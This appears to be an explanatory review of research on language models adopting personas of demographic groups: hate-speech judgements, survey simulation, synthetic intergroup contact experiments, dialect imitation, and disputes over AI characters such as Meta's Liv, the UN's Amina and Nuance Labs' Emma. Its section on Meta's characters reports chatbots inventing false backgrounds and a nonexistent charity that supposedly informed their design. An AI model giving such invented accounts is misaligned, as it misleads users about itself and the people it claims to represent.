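In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) tested whether models given personas could stand in for different groups in judging hate speech. They used nearly 40,000 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that people of known gender, race, religion, politics and sexuality had judged to be hate speech or not. They gave three models a short instruction, such as "Adopt the identity of" followed by a group, and asked them to make the same judgements.

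To compare two sets of judgements, they used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two groups agree on 85% of comments and would agree on 60% by chance, κ is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. Each figure in the table measures agreement between the two groups in a pair. In the last column, Llama 3.1 played a member of one group and predicted how the other group would react, as in "You are a man. Would women consider the following comment to be hate speech?"

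| Pair of groups | Real people | Nemo personas | Llama 3.1 personas | Llama 3.1 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Llama 3.1's personas disagreed with each other far more than real people do. So did those of the third model, Qwen 3, with values between 0.14 and 0.40. Nemo's personas seem much more realistic, except on politics. Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo may be the best calibrated of the set-ups for preserving differences between groups.

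However, other figures in the study undermine this suggestion. Nemo's men and women agreed with each other about as much as real men and women do. But when Piot and Parapar compared the personas' judgements with those of real people, every agreement score was slightly below zero, which is no better than chance. The amount of disagreement between simulated groups is therefore weak evidence about whether either group is realistic.

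Llama 3.1 did much better when it predicted a group's reaction than when it rated comments in character. When it played a woman and gave her own judgement, its agreement with the majority of all the human raters was 0.04. When it played a man and predicted what women would think, the agreement was 0.37. This supports the advice from Anthis and colleagues to ask models for predictions instead of role-play. But the predictions also made the groups too similar. The predicted men and women agreed with each other at 0.86, while real men and women agreed at 0.65. In the inkblot experiment by Zhao and colleagues, predictions made Republicans and Democrats far too different, so predictions can err in either direction.

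The study also looked at comments aimed at a rater's own group, where a company would presumably most want that group's opinion. Real women agreed less with other raters about comments aimed at women (0.37) than about other comments (0.53). Llama 3.1's simulated women scored about 0.03 in both cases. Real Black and gay raters agreed more with others about comments aimed at their own groups, and Llama's personas for those groups shifted in the same direction. Neither of the other models followed the human pattern consistently.

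These were small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the prompts contained only an identity. The comparisons for politics and sexuality used only about 100 comments each. Larger models with fuller profiles may well do better. But a company that already uses a small model needs to know whether a persona improves on having none. Without a persona, Llama 3.1's agreement with human judgements was between 0.50 and 0.73 on the comments that both groups in a pair had rated, so adding an identity seems to have lowered its agreement.

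### What brings simulated answers closer

The most obvious improvement is to give the model more information about each person. The best-known result so far, the 85% score from Park and colleagues, came from using interviews. Park and colleagues also found that accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups when the model was given interviews than when it was given only demographic descriptions.

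That score is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If they repeat 80% of them after two weeks, the model matches only 68%. We also can't compare the score directly with Pew's average error, which measures accuracy for groups rather than individuals. Interviews may well improve both, but a model can match many individuals just by giving the most common answer, so a good score for individuals doesn't guarantee an accurate poll.

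More information helps only if the model gives it the right weight. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi, Young and Ferrara, 2026) tested this with two surveys from the United States and one from South Korea about false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals. Participants said whether they believed each claim and whether they would share it. They also described their attitudes, their habits and the people they talk to. Several models received these descriptions and answered the questions about belief and sharing in the participants' place.

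Real people's belief in a claim and their willingness to share it were related but distinct, with correlations of 0.61, 0.42 and 0.34 in the three surveys. People share claims they doubt because the claims are funny or annoying, or because a friend would be interested. In the models' simulated answers, belief and sharing were too closely linked. Those answers also depended too much on people's attitudes and habits, and hardly at all on whom those people talk to.

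Everything in the profiles together explained only about 4 to 23% of the variation in the real participants' answers, but far more of the variation in the simulated participants' answers. Real people are less consistent than their profiles suggest, so a model that treats each fact about someone as a reason for the next answer will produce a person who is too consistent. This may be one reason why Pew's twins, whose profiles included 71 earlier answers about politics and society, were more partisan than the people they represented. Pew could test this by removing some of those answers and running the survey again.

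Training a model on real survey answers is a more thorough remedy. The behavior that training rewards seems to matter as much as the data, judging by the contrast between Skobelev and colleagues' results and Ziaei's. Wu and Bodhwani describe methods that train a model to reproduce the whole spread of a group's answers instead of only the most common one.

They also describe how to test such a model fairly. Researchers should keep some questions, groups and combinations of traits out of the training data, then test the model on them. They should check that the surveys used for training and testing do not overlap, since otherwise the model may be repeating what it learned. They should also report results for each group, because the average can improve even if the model gets worse for some groups.

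Even a model that passes these tests can learn only from the questions people were asked and the answers they were allowed to give. It can also go out of date. A model trained on American surveys from early 2025, for example, could not have predicted from them how far Trump's approval among Republicans would fall over the following year.

The newest model in any of these tests is GPT-6-sol, which Verasight used to predict elections, not opinions. Pew's results are for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, and Pew says that newer models and better methods could reduce the errors. None of the tests used Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026, and none tested the methods of commercial firms such as Aaru. Opus 4.6's and GPT-5.1's estimates of how many Americans are dissatisfied with the way things are going differed by 30 points, so a good result for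 one model or firm is little evidence about another. Anyone who wants to rely on a newer model will need to compare its answers with real people's answers to questions first asked after its training ended.

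## Whether users gain from talking to a simulated member of another group

Users can still learn from a simulated voice that misrepresents a group if their own idea of the group is even less accurate. Someone could therefore accept most of the evidence that models misportray groups and still think users benefit from questioning a simulated opponent or foreigner.

Most experiments on this question start from intergroup contact theory, which the psychologist Gordon Allport set out in 1954. He held that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice when both sides have equal status, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of an institution such as a school. A later review of over 500 studies found that contact usually reduces prejudice even when some of these conditions are missing, though researchers still dispute how strong the evidence is. Contact teaches people about the other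 group, but it seems to reduce prejudice mostly by making them less anxious and more empathetic. However, people avoid contact because they fear being judged or giving offence, and they expect the conversation to be more unpleasant than it turns out to be. In synthetic contact, the user talks to a chatbot that represents a member of another group, so no person from that group is there to judge them.

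### Five experiments with simulated partisans

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,960 American Democrats and Republicans. The researchers preregistered all five, recording their planned analyses in advance.

The researchers first measured how much people dislike talking to the other side. Each of 608 participants chose repeatedly between a three-minute chat about immigration with a member of the other party and time spent reflecting on their own death. The reflection time varied until the two options seemed equally bad, and participants had to carry out their final choice. On average, a chat with a real person was as bad as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death, compared with 5.06 minutes for a chat with a bot. The medians were much closer, at 3.38 minutes for the person and 3.00 for the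 bot. So a typical participant minded the bot almost as much as the person, and the large gap in averages comes from a minority who would accept much more time thinking about death to avoid a human opponent.

Their fears seem to have been exaggerated. None of the conversations between real opponents contained insults or swearing. In one, a Republican agreed with a Democrat that people should immigrate legally but that doing so is harder than many think. The Republican added that this view was unpopular among other Republicans, so they could not fully identify as one. The Democrat felt much the same about Democrats.

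In the second experiment, 500 people spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy while it played a typical member of the other party. Their warmth towards that party rose by 4.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About half of them became warmer, and most of the others didn't change. The experiment had no comparison group, so some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

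The third experiment dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 679 Democrats to talk to a simulated Republican, debate cats and dogs with a bot, or play Space Invaders. Those who had talked to the simulated Republican rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 17.0 and 17.1 in the other two groups. The difference from the cats-and-dogs group was a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.58). That is large for a ten-minute conversation, although the average rating was still cold.

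Warmer ratings matter more if they change what people do. In the fourth experiment, 1,069 people chatted for five minutes with either an opposing partisan bot about immigration or the cats-and-dogs bot. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and thinking about death for three minutes. Of those who had talked to the partisan bot, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the others. The difference was statistically significant among Republicans but not among Democrats. Because the alternative was so unpleasant, the result provides little evidence about who would seek out such a conversation in everyday life.

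The last experiment tested whether the warmth lasts. Right after a five-minute chat, Democrats who had talked to a Republican bot were 9.75 points warmer towards Republicans than the comparison group. A week later the gap was about one point, which could be due to chance. An analysis using ranks, which suits data with many ratings near zero, suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. When the researchers combined this follow-up with one from the third experiment, the remaining effect was d = 0.12, or 0.26 among the more extreme half of participants. They suggest that people could repeat the conversations, but haven't tested whether that makes the warmth last.

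For the experiments on real conversations and lasting warmth, the researchers also rewrote the bot's instructions, telling it to be warm and funny, to acknowledge what was reasonable in the other side's view, and to admit where its own side is wrong. Many real partisans do none of this, so these results apply to contact with an unusually gracious opponent.

Lira Luttges and colleagues think the conversations worked mainly by giving people information. In transcripts scored by a language model, the partisan bots contradicted stereotypes far more often than the cats-and-dogs bot did. But a bot that debates pets represents no group, so it had no stereotypes to contradict. The second experiment provides better evidence. Democrats whose beliefs about Republicans became more accurate also tended to become warmer toward them, though Republicans showed no such link. If information is what helps,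 users might gain as much from a plain report of what Republicans think, without role-play, but none of the five experiments included such a report.

### When an inaccurate voice corrects a user

The second experiment also compared people's beliefs about the other party with the truth. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with six statements, such as "I would describe myself as environmentally responsible", and guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers put the same statements to the bots.

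| Party described | Its members' average | The other party's average guess | The bot's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 2.16 | 3.08 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 3.96 | 4.58 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican bot expressed less concern about the environment than real Republicans do, and the Democratic bot expressed more than real Democrats do. Yet after the conversations, members of both parties had more accurate beliefs about the other.

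To see how this can happen, suppose a user's guess is g, the bot's position is b, and the user moves some fraction w of the way towards the bot:

new guess = g + w(b − g)

The bot's position lies between the average Democrat's guess and the truth, so any movement towards it makes the guess more accurate. Moving halfway raises the guess from 2.16 to 2.62 and cuts the error from 1.57 to 1.11. Adopting the bot's position completely would cut the error to 0.65.

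The truth lies between the average Republican's guess and the Democratic bot's position, so whether the bot helps here depends on how much the user trusts it. A user who starts from the average guess and moves about 30% of the way toward the bot's position would be almost exactly right. Moving more than about 60% of the way would make the guess worse than before, and adopting the bot's position completely would more than double the error, from 0.19 to 0.43.

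These averages understate how wrong individual Republicans were, because guesses that were too high and too low cancel out. Their individual guesses were off by about 0.70 on average, so a bot that was off by 0.43 could still be more accurate than many of them. After the conversation, their average error fell to about 0.54, and the average error for Democrats fell from 1.68 to 1.05.

Talking to a distorted simulation harms users who are already closer to the truth than it is. A Democrat who knows many Republicans and guesses 3.7 can only lose accuracy by moving towards a bot at 3.08. The World Cup survey is a more troubling example. Someone who guessed that half of Hispanic Americans were likely to follow the tournament was only eight points too high. Of Pew's twins, 97% were likely to follow it, so repeated conversations with characters like them would push the guess further from the truth.

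The outcome also depends on whether the model and the user have learned the same stereotype. If a sighted user and a model both learned about blindness mostly from sighted people, the model's blind character will confirm what the user already thinks. The user's guess may hardly change, but hearing it in the first person may well make them more confident in it. So the evidence that models sound like outsiders matters more here than the size of their errors.

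Warmth can also increase without any gain in accuracy. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 took the identity of a user's own party or the opposing one, and followed instructions to agree or disagree with the user. According to the title, challenging expectations reduced polarization. But a simulated Republican instructed to agree with a Democrat is not evidence of what Republicans believe. The Democrat may still feel warmer towards Republicans, and then be disappointed when a real one disagrees.

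### Japanese students and a chatbot built from a real discussion

Basing the chatbot on what members of the group have said should reduce these errors. Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GroupEnvoy* with three Chinese students at Japanese universities. The students introduced themselves, discussed how Japanese and Chinese residents of an imaginary dormitory could live together, and wrote a plan. The researchers gave this material to Gemini 3 Pro and told it to represent the students, to signal when it was going beyond what they had discussed, and not to approve proposals that contradicted their views.

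Seventeen Japanese students then wrote plans for the same dormitory in groups of two or three. Nine consulted the chatbot for half an hour, while the other eight spent that time reading and discussing a document with the same material. All the students answered questionnaires before and after, covering eight measures that included anxiety about meeting Chinese students, understanding of their perspective, empathy, and willingness to meet them.

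The chatbot users did not change significantly more or less than the readers on any of the eight measures. Both groups improved on most of them, but every participant received the material in some form, so part of the improvement could come from doing the task or answering the same questions twice.

The largest difference was in anxiety, which fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale among chatbot users (from 5.30 to 4.13) and by 0.34 among readers (from 4.40 to 4.06). Hata and colleagues think a larger sample might have confirmed an advantage for the chatbot. That is possible, but the chatbot users may have improved more just because they started out more anxious. The experiment had too few people to establish a useful effect or rule one out.

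In interviews, three of the nine chatbot users said they had stopped trying to imagine the Chinese students' point of view because they left that to the chatbot. One recalled thinking that "GroupEnvoy would handle that for me". Three others began by trying to see things from the Chinese students' side but became more interested in reaching agreement. Six of the eight readers described keeping up the effort. Perspective-taking seems to reduce prejudice through the effort it requires, and a chatbot that supplies the other side's view on demand makes that effort easy to skip.

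Five chatbot users also experienced the chatbot as a representative of a group rather than as three individuals, and one explained that it mostly summarised the students' views. Five of the readers, who had the students' introductions in front of them, said they could picture real individuals. The chatbot had instructions to mention individual members' backgrounds, but it increasingly spoke for the group as the discussion went on. A chatbot can therefore flatten the differences between people even when its source material is varied and authentic.

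The chatbot was mostly faithful to its sources, the three Chinese students. Two of them checked its 30 replies. One judged that 29 matched what the group had said or thought, and the other judged that 28 did. The errors included mixing up members' biographies and inventing details. Despite this overall accuracy, the chatbot had no demonstrated advantage over a written document.

The interviews also suggested that readers became more eager to meet Chinese students, while chatbot users only became less reluctant. The questionnaires don't support this contrast, since willingness to meet Chinese students rose by about 0.7 points in both groups.

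### What the assumed identity adds

A chatbot can also sometimes improve attitudes towards a group without pretending to belong to it. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation slightly reduced prejudice (d = −0.12) and increased support for pro-immigration policies. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o discussed transgender rights with people in terms that fitted their moral values, and their support for those rights rose. The partisan experiments produced larger immediate effects than the immigration conversations, but they measured a different outcome, warmth towards a party, so the figures don't show that role-play works better.

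In Wu's (2026) master's thesis, *Can AI-Mediated Intergroup Contact Improve Intergroup Attitudes?*, 76 European Canadian students talked for 15 minutes with either a chatbot presented as a Chinese international student or one with no cultural identity. Both chatbots followed friendship-building prompts, but only the Chinese character's were about culture, so the study did not test the effect of identity alone. Students who talked to the Chinese character liked their chatbot more, and their interest in Chinese culture grew more in one of two analyses, but the two groups did not differ significantly in warmth towards Chinese students afterwards (p = 0.78). The sample was small enough to miss a modest effect.

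Conversations can also change people's attitudes without clearly changing their behavior. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had 658 White Americans talk with GPT-4o, either about Latin American immigrants or, in a control group, about technology. The chatbot presented immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as culturally separate. Participants who heard either of the first two framings became less likely to see immigrants as a separate group and were more willing to help. But the conversations had no significant direct effect on what participants did.

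The framing that stressed separateness was included to test whether such a chatbot could do harm. People whose own wording moved closer to the language of that framing were less willing to help immigrants, but this may be because people who were already unwilling found that language appealing.

A video game experiment provides stronger evidence of a backfire. *Watching violent Black video game characters increases unconscious bias in White viewers* (Petrova, 2026) reports that seeing a Black character commit violence increased White participants' unconscious prejudice. Black participants who watched the same footage reported less overt racism. Watching a character is different from talking to one, but the result is a reason not to assume that any exposure to a simulated member of a group will help. Testing a character on one audience also may not reveal its effect on another.

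### From parties to cultures, races and disabilities

Political parties are a favourable case for synthetic contact because their members share some opinions by choice, surveys can measure those opinions, and many users are badly wrong about them. For example, a simulated Republican who worries about pollution can correct a user's belief that Republicans don't care about it.

Users may wrongly assume that a disability explains everything about a person. Suppose someone talks to a simulated blind woman who is charming and well informed but relates every subject to her blindness. The user may come away warmer towards blind people but more convinced that blindness is the main thing about them. Researchers who measured only warmth would count this as a success. They could also ask users how much they think blind people differ from one another, and whether they think blindness explains a blind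 person's views on tax.

People also avoid contact for different reasons. A Democrat may dread an argument with a Republican, while many people avoid talking about disability or race because they fear saying something hurtful. A chatbot can help with that fear, and one of the Japanese students was relieved that it had no feelings to hurt. But some participants in both groups still worried about offending a real Chinese student or struggling to communicate. *From Interaction to Attitude* (2025) notes substantial evidence that social contact reduces the stigma of mental illness, which is one reason to test chatbots for that purpose. A chatbot would still have to lead people towards real contact, or at least not become an excuse to avoid it.

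Goodwill towards one member of a group doesn't automatically spread to the rest. According to Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact*, it spreads better when people remain aware that their partner belongs to the group, but too much emphasis on group differences can make them anxious and reinforce the division between groups. Designers of personas face the same problem, since users may learn little about Nigerians from a simulated Nigerian who hardly mentions Nigeria, but one who mentions it constantly becomes a stereotype. In *GroupEnvoy*, only two of the seventeen participants said in interviews that their attitude to Chinese people in general had changed. One participant explained that students who choose Japan are not typical. On the questionnaires, however, attitudes to Chinese people in general warmed by about half a point in both groups.

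### Taking a perspective and being heard

Another difference is power. In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe (2012) paired Mexican immigrants with White Americans in Arizona, and Palestinians with Israelis, for short exchanges by video and text. One person described the difficulties of life in their society (perspective-giving), and the other had to summarise the account accurately (perspective-taking).

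White Americans and Israelis felt better about the other group after taking its perspective, while Mexican immigrants and Palestinians gained more from giving their own. Palestinians who wrote about the same subject in an essay that no Israeli read showed no change, so expressing their views was not enough. Saxe told MIT News that being heard can partly address the problem when a group sees being neglected and disregarded as the biggest obstacle to progress.

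Synthetic contact mostly lets users take another group's perspective, which suits members of the more powerful group. *GroupEnvoy* used Japanese students as its users partly for this reason. In *AI as a deliberative partner*, Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots presenting another culture's perspective increased empathy among Americans but not among Latin Americans. This fits the earlier finding about power, but the same result could occur if the chatbots portrayed one culture better than the other.

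A developer could reverse the roles, so that a Palestinian describes her life to a simulated Israeli who listens and summarises. But if she knows that no Israeli will ever read what she wrote, she is in much the same position as the Palestinians who wrote essays. The simulation could also mislead her, since an interested and respectful response from a model is not evidence that Israelis would respond that way.

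In the dormitory experiment, the Chinese students gave their perspective, and Japanese students used it. But Hata and colleagues measured only the Japanese students' attitudes, so we don't know whether the Chinese students felt heard. The researchers could have sent them the finished plans, explained what had changed because of their suggestions, and asked them.

Other designs use AI to help real people talk to each other. In *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues used a chatbot to guide online discussions among 128 Afghans from ethnic groups with a long history of conflict. Participants could get replies from members of the other groups, and their prejudice and anxiety fell. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares conversations with a language model to deliberative polls, in which members of the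 public discuss policy together. The polls narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average opinions, but the conversations with a model did not.

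## What the people portrayed say, and disputes over AI characters

Researchers who study synthetic contact usually ask users what they think of a group after the conversation, but seldom ask the group's members what they think of the simulated voice. Most of the studies that do ask have tested how members react to a model using their dialect or slang, which it can do without claiming to belong to the group.

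### Suggestions in African American English and Queer slang

Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues tested whether people rely more on a model that talks as they do (*Not Like Us, Hunty*, FAccT 2025). The participants were 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang, all living in the United States. African American English has its own grammar, in which "She be working late" means that she regularly works late. Queer slang is a set of words and phrases used mainly by LGBTQ+ people and heavily influenced by Black drag and ballroom culture.

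Each participant watched two short videos full of details that are easy to miss, then answered hard questions, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. The model offered suggestions in standard American English after one video and in the participant's own way of speaking after the other. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants accepted the model's response instead of working out the answer themselves.

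Each suggestion was a friendly, moderately confident phrase without the answer itself, built from parts such as "I'd be happy to help" and "I would say it's", so participants had to decide from the wording alone. GPT-4 had written the phrases beforehand. For African American English, it translated standard phrases using real examples. The researchers had no collection of modern Queer slang, so they told GPT-4 to imitate celebrities such as the drag performer RuPaul. They kept only phrases that at least four out of five online reviewers recognised as the intended kind of speech.

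The numbers in the table give the size of each difference in standard deviations.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No significant difference (0.03) |
| Satisfaction | Higher with standard English (0.20) | No significant difference (0.07) |
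| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
| Social presence | No significant difference (0.05) | Higher with Queer slang (0.23) |
| Preferred model | Standard English (0.44) | No significant difference (0.01) |

Basoah and colleagues expected people to favour their own way of speaking on every measure. The only result that fits is that Queer slang speakers felt more social presence, a sense of connection with the model, when it used slang. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the model when it used standard English, but for Queer slang speakers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

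Even among African American English speakers, the effect on reliance was only about an eighth of a standard deviation, much weaker than their stated preference. A developer who only asked people which model they liked would therefore overestimate how much the dialect changed their behavior.

The Queer slang speakers had to pick one of the two models, and about half picked each, so individuals may have had a preference even though the group had none on average. In their comments, about 32% expressed positive feelings about the slang, including one who enjoyed being called "diva", while 7% called it exaggerated and 5% called it disrespectful. One participant wrote, "Even people who use LGBTQ slang don't talk like that constantly." Imitating drag celebrities may have made this worse, since few people talk in everyday life the way RuPaul does on television.

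Some African American English speakers objected to the imitation. One disliked the idea of an AI using the dialect, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Basoah and colleagues suggest that many saw the model as claiming a cultural identity it could not have. But participants in this group called the dialect disrespectful in only 1.4% of their comments, while they said standard English was easier to understand in about 16% and mentioned its formality in 12%. A few participants thought the dialect made the model sound uneducated. So the preference for standard English seems to come partly from what people expect of software and partly from an old stigma against the way many Black Americans speak. A developer who used only standard English because of this result would be going along with that stigma.

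Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because many people grow up speaking African American English with their families, whereas most people who use Queer slang learn it later. They also warn that the setting matters, since participants were answering factual questions and might welcome slang in a casual chat.

The statistical comparisons covered only the 399 African American English speakers and 406 Queer slang speakers who recognised that the model was using their way of speaking. If some of the others noticed the attempt but found it unconvincing, leaving them out made the imitation look better than it was. Nobody could take part in both versions, so the study can't show how Black queer people compared the two. The model also never claimed to be Black or queer, so the experiment tests only a persona's style. Members of these groups might react quite differently to a model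 that said "I, as a Black woman".

### Voices that members welcomed

People may react differently to hearing a dialect than to reading it. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, asked African American English speakers to judge prepared conversations with chatbots in common roles, such as doctor or teacher. The researchers wrote each reply and then translated it into the dialect, so the advice was the same in every version. Participants often rated the written dialect lower than standard English, as in the FAccT experiment. But they liked spoken chatbots that had an African American voice and used the dialect lightly.

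One possible reason is that the models conveyed the dialect in writing mostly by respelling words to show pronunciation, more than three times per reply on average at the strongest setting. Respelled words can look like mockery, while a voice conveys an accent without respelling. But the participants judged finished recordings, so we don't know whether they would have liked the voice as much in their own conversations.

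People who use communication aids have a more direct interest in how a synthetic voice sounds. In the survey for *Me, Myself, and My Voice*, which covered eight countries, non-binary and transgender people and those born outside the United States rated their current voices as a poorer match for their identity. The researchers then asked participants about their cultural background and generated voices to match it. In interviews, participants connected a fitting voice with accent, belonging and recognising themselves, but they wanted it for speaking their own words.

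Other disabled people have mixed views of language models. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reviews studies in which autistic workers called a model "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication, while focus group participants found models' writing about disability subtly offensive and reductive. When models explained ableism (prejudice against disabled people), some disabled people found the explanations "cold, calculated, and condescending". A model can come across this way without adopting a persona, so forbidding persona prompts would not remove the problem.

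Researchers sometimes ask people close to a group instead of its members. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, studied Persona-L, a program that lets designers talk to simulated people with Down syndrome. They interviewed ten caregivers and professionals and concluded that stereotypes could come from the program's tone and screen design as well as from what the personas said. One common stereotype, that people with Down syndrome are always cheerful and affectionate, is flattering but leaves little room for a person's individual character.

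Wu and colleagues also built a detector that flags stereotypes in the personas' replies. It scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but GPT-4 had generated most of the examples from only 30 sentences, so the test sentences probably resembled the training sentences. Wu and colleagues argue that caregivers can speak reliably for people who can't give feedback. But many people with Down syndrome can say what they think of a persona, and nobody in this study asked them. As with autism, relatives may want something different from what the people portrayed want.

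*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) shows what consulting a community can involve. The project set up an Indigenous advisory committee, and Indigenous employees recorded speakers in person to help the speakers feel comfortable talking naturally. The project paid the speakers fairly and sought rules that would let Indigenous people decide how anyone used the recordings later. It did not simulate an Aboriginal person, so it is evidence about how to consult people, not about whether they would welcome such a character.

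### An Aboriginal presenter of wildlife videos

In December 2025, videos about Australian animals began appearing online under the name Bush Legend. Their presenter, Jarren, looks like an Aboriginal man, and AI generates both him and the animals. His creator, Keagan Mason, lives in New Zealand and is not Indigenous Australian. Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind 'digital blackface' controversy revealed as living in NZ* reports that the Bush Legend pages have more than 200,000 followers and that Mason charges subscribers $3.49 a month.

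Critics object to the character and to who made it. Terri Janke, a lawyer of Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam descent who specialises in Indigenous cultural property, told NITV in *No Mob, No Country* that Jarren takes space from real First Nations voices. She said she would rather see real Indigenous rangers. Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies, said that the character and the didgeridoo music create an impression of cultural authority without accountability to a community. Peter Lucas-Jones, who heads the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, said that non-Indigenous people who develop Indigenous content must work with Indigenous people.

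Mason replied that the videos are about wildlife and conservation, that he has always labelled them as digitally created, and that they don't represent any cultural group. He also had Jarren tell viewers that the character was not there to represent any culture, and that people who disliked the videos could scroll on.

This reply is partly persuasive. A fact about a redback spider is equally true whoever presents it, and Mason never claimed to be passing on Aboriginal knowledge. But the videos use didgeridoo sounds and, according to a wildlife guide whom NITV interviewed, ceremonial paint. Mason could leave these out if they add nothing, and if they make the videos more convincing or popular, he is profiting from Aboriginal culture while denying that it is part of the work. He also can't control what viewers believe about Jarren with a disclaimer, since many followers thought Jarren was a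 real man despite the labels.

### Characters with invented lives

Meta's character Liv made more personal claims, describing itself on its Facebook and Instagram profile as a "Proud Black queer momma of 2 & truth-teller". The profile was labeled "AI managed by Meta", and its photographs, including some of Liv's supposed children on a beach, had small watermarks identifying them as AI-generated. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) reports that many of the posts were at least a year old when the character became widely known in January 2025.

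When the Washington Post columnist Karen Attiah, who is Black, asked Liv how it celebrated its African American heritage, it mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and its mother's fried chicken and collard greens. In an interview for NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025), Attiah called the answer stereotypical. Liv told her it had a Black father and a white mother, but told other users it came from an Italian American family. The model seems to have made up a new background for Liv, including its race, in each conversation.

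Liv also told Attiah that its creators were ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. News reports repeated this widely, but Attiah said she didn't take it at face value, and a chatbot's account of who built it is poor evidence. Another Meta character, Grandpa Brian, told Morrow that its creators had interviewed 100 retirees through a New York charity, which turned out not to exist. A user who asked it whether Meta had consulted older Black people would have received a detailed and false answer.

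Meta deleted the accounts. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) quotes Meta's explanation that the accounts were part of an early experiment and that it was removing them to fix a bug that prevented users from blocking them. Meta did not address the complaint about race. When NPR asked Attiah whether she wanted AI characters to be diverse, she replied that she would prefer humans.

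*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes Amina, a character created by United Nations University, a research body of the UN. She is a simulated Sudanese refugee in Chad's Metche camp, and aid workers could question her about refugees' needs. The project also created Abdalla, a simulated commander from a Sudanese paramilitary force, so that mediators could practise negotiating. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, Amina told a reporter that she had fled Al Junaynah in June 2023 and was trying to keep her children safe.

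The model behind Amina could look up surveys and reports about refugees, along with local news, literature and posts from diaspora forums. Albrecht tested her on 20 questions from four surveys that were not in this collection, and she got 16 right (80%). With so few questions, her true accuracy could plausibly be from about 58% to 92%. The test also provides little evidence of her accuracy on subjects that aid agencies have never surveyed refugees about, where a simulated refugee would be most useful and hardest to check.

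The project invited aid workers, mediators and academics to a workshop in May 2025, and many of them objected. In *Ask Amina* (Madad, 2025), Grainne O'Hara, a former director at the UN's refugee agency, asked why anyone would build a synthetic refugee when real ones can speak for themselves. An anonymous participant said that if the characters reflected reports the agencies had written, the agencies were "just talking to ourselves". *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that participants also worried that such characters could play down real suffering. Neither account identifies any of these critics as a refugee.

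The makers replied that Amina was a quick demonstration built to raise such questions before someone else deployed a similar system without asking them. Albrecht argues that a simulated survey may be better than no data where fighting or disease makes real interviews impossible, and that it should supplement surveys of real people elsewhere. Albrecht's first argument is the stronger one, but an agency that can't interview refugees also can't compare Amina's answers with theirs, so it would have to rely on answers it couldn't check.

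The UN's refugee agency has also used AI in a way that avoids this problem. The UN Innovation Network's *Data with Dignity* describes a system from the agency's Jordan office that transcribes refugees' one-minute recorded messages and sorts them by theme. The software may sort the messages badly, but they come from refugees who chose to record them.

### Emma and the actress who licensed her face

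On 9 November 2026, the Seattle company Nuance Labs introduced Emma, an AI persona that looks and sounds like a Black woman and talks with users by video. Emma's face and voice belong to Courtney Goffney, an actress and dancer who licensed them to the company and helped it capture her expressions and way of speaking. HeadTopics' *La IA Emma pierde el control al repetir la letra A* reports that the licence was paid and limited.

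Hindustan Times' *AI avatar Emma malfunctions in spooky video* reports that Goffney also ruled out race, religion and politics as topics for Emma, to keep "my identity and my career in a safe place apart from Emma". This is much more control than most people have over their likeness online.

Black Enterprise's *Critics Call Nuance Labs' AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (2026) quotes Danyale Freeman, who wrote in EBONY that Emma's looks and personality repeat negative stereotypes of Black women, and called the character a form of "technological slavery". Freeman connected Emma to Black women losing their jobs while companies sell an imitation of them. The entrepreneur Nicole Walters criticised the lack of Black people on the company's team. Nuance Labs says that Emma has a distinct personality and can disagree with users, and that the company always identifies her as AI.

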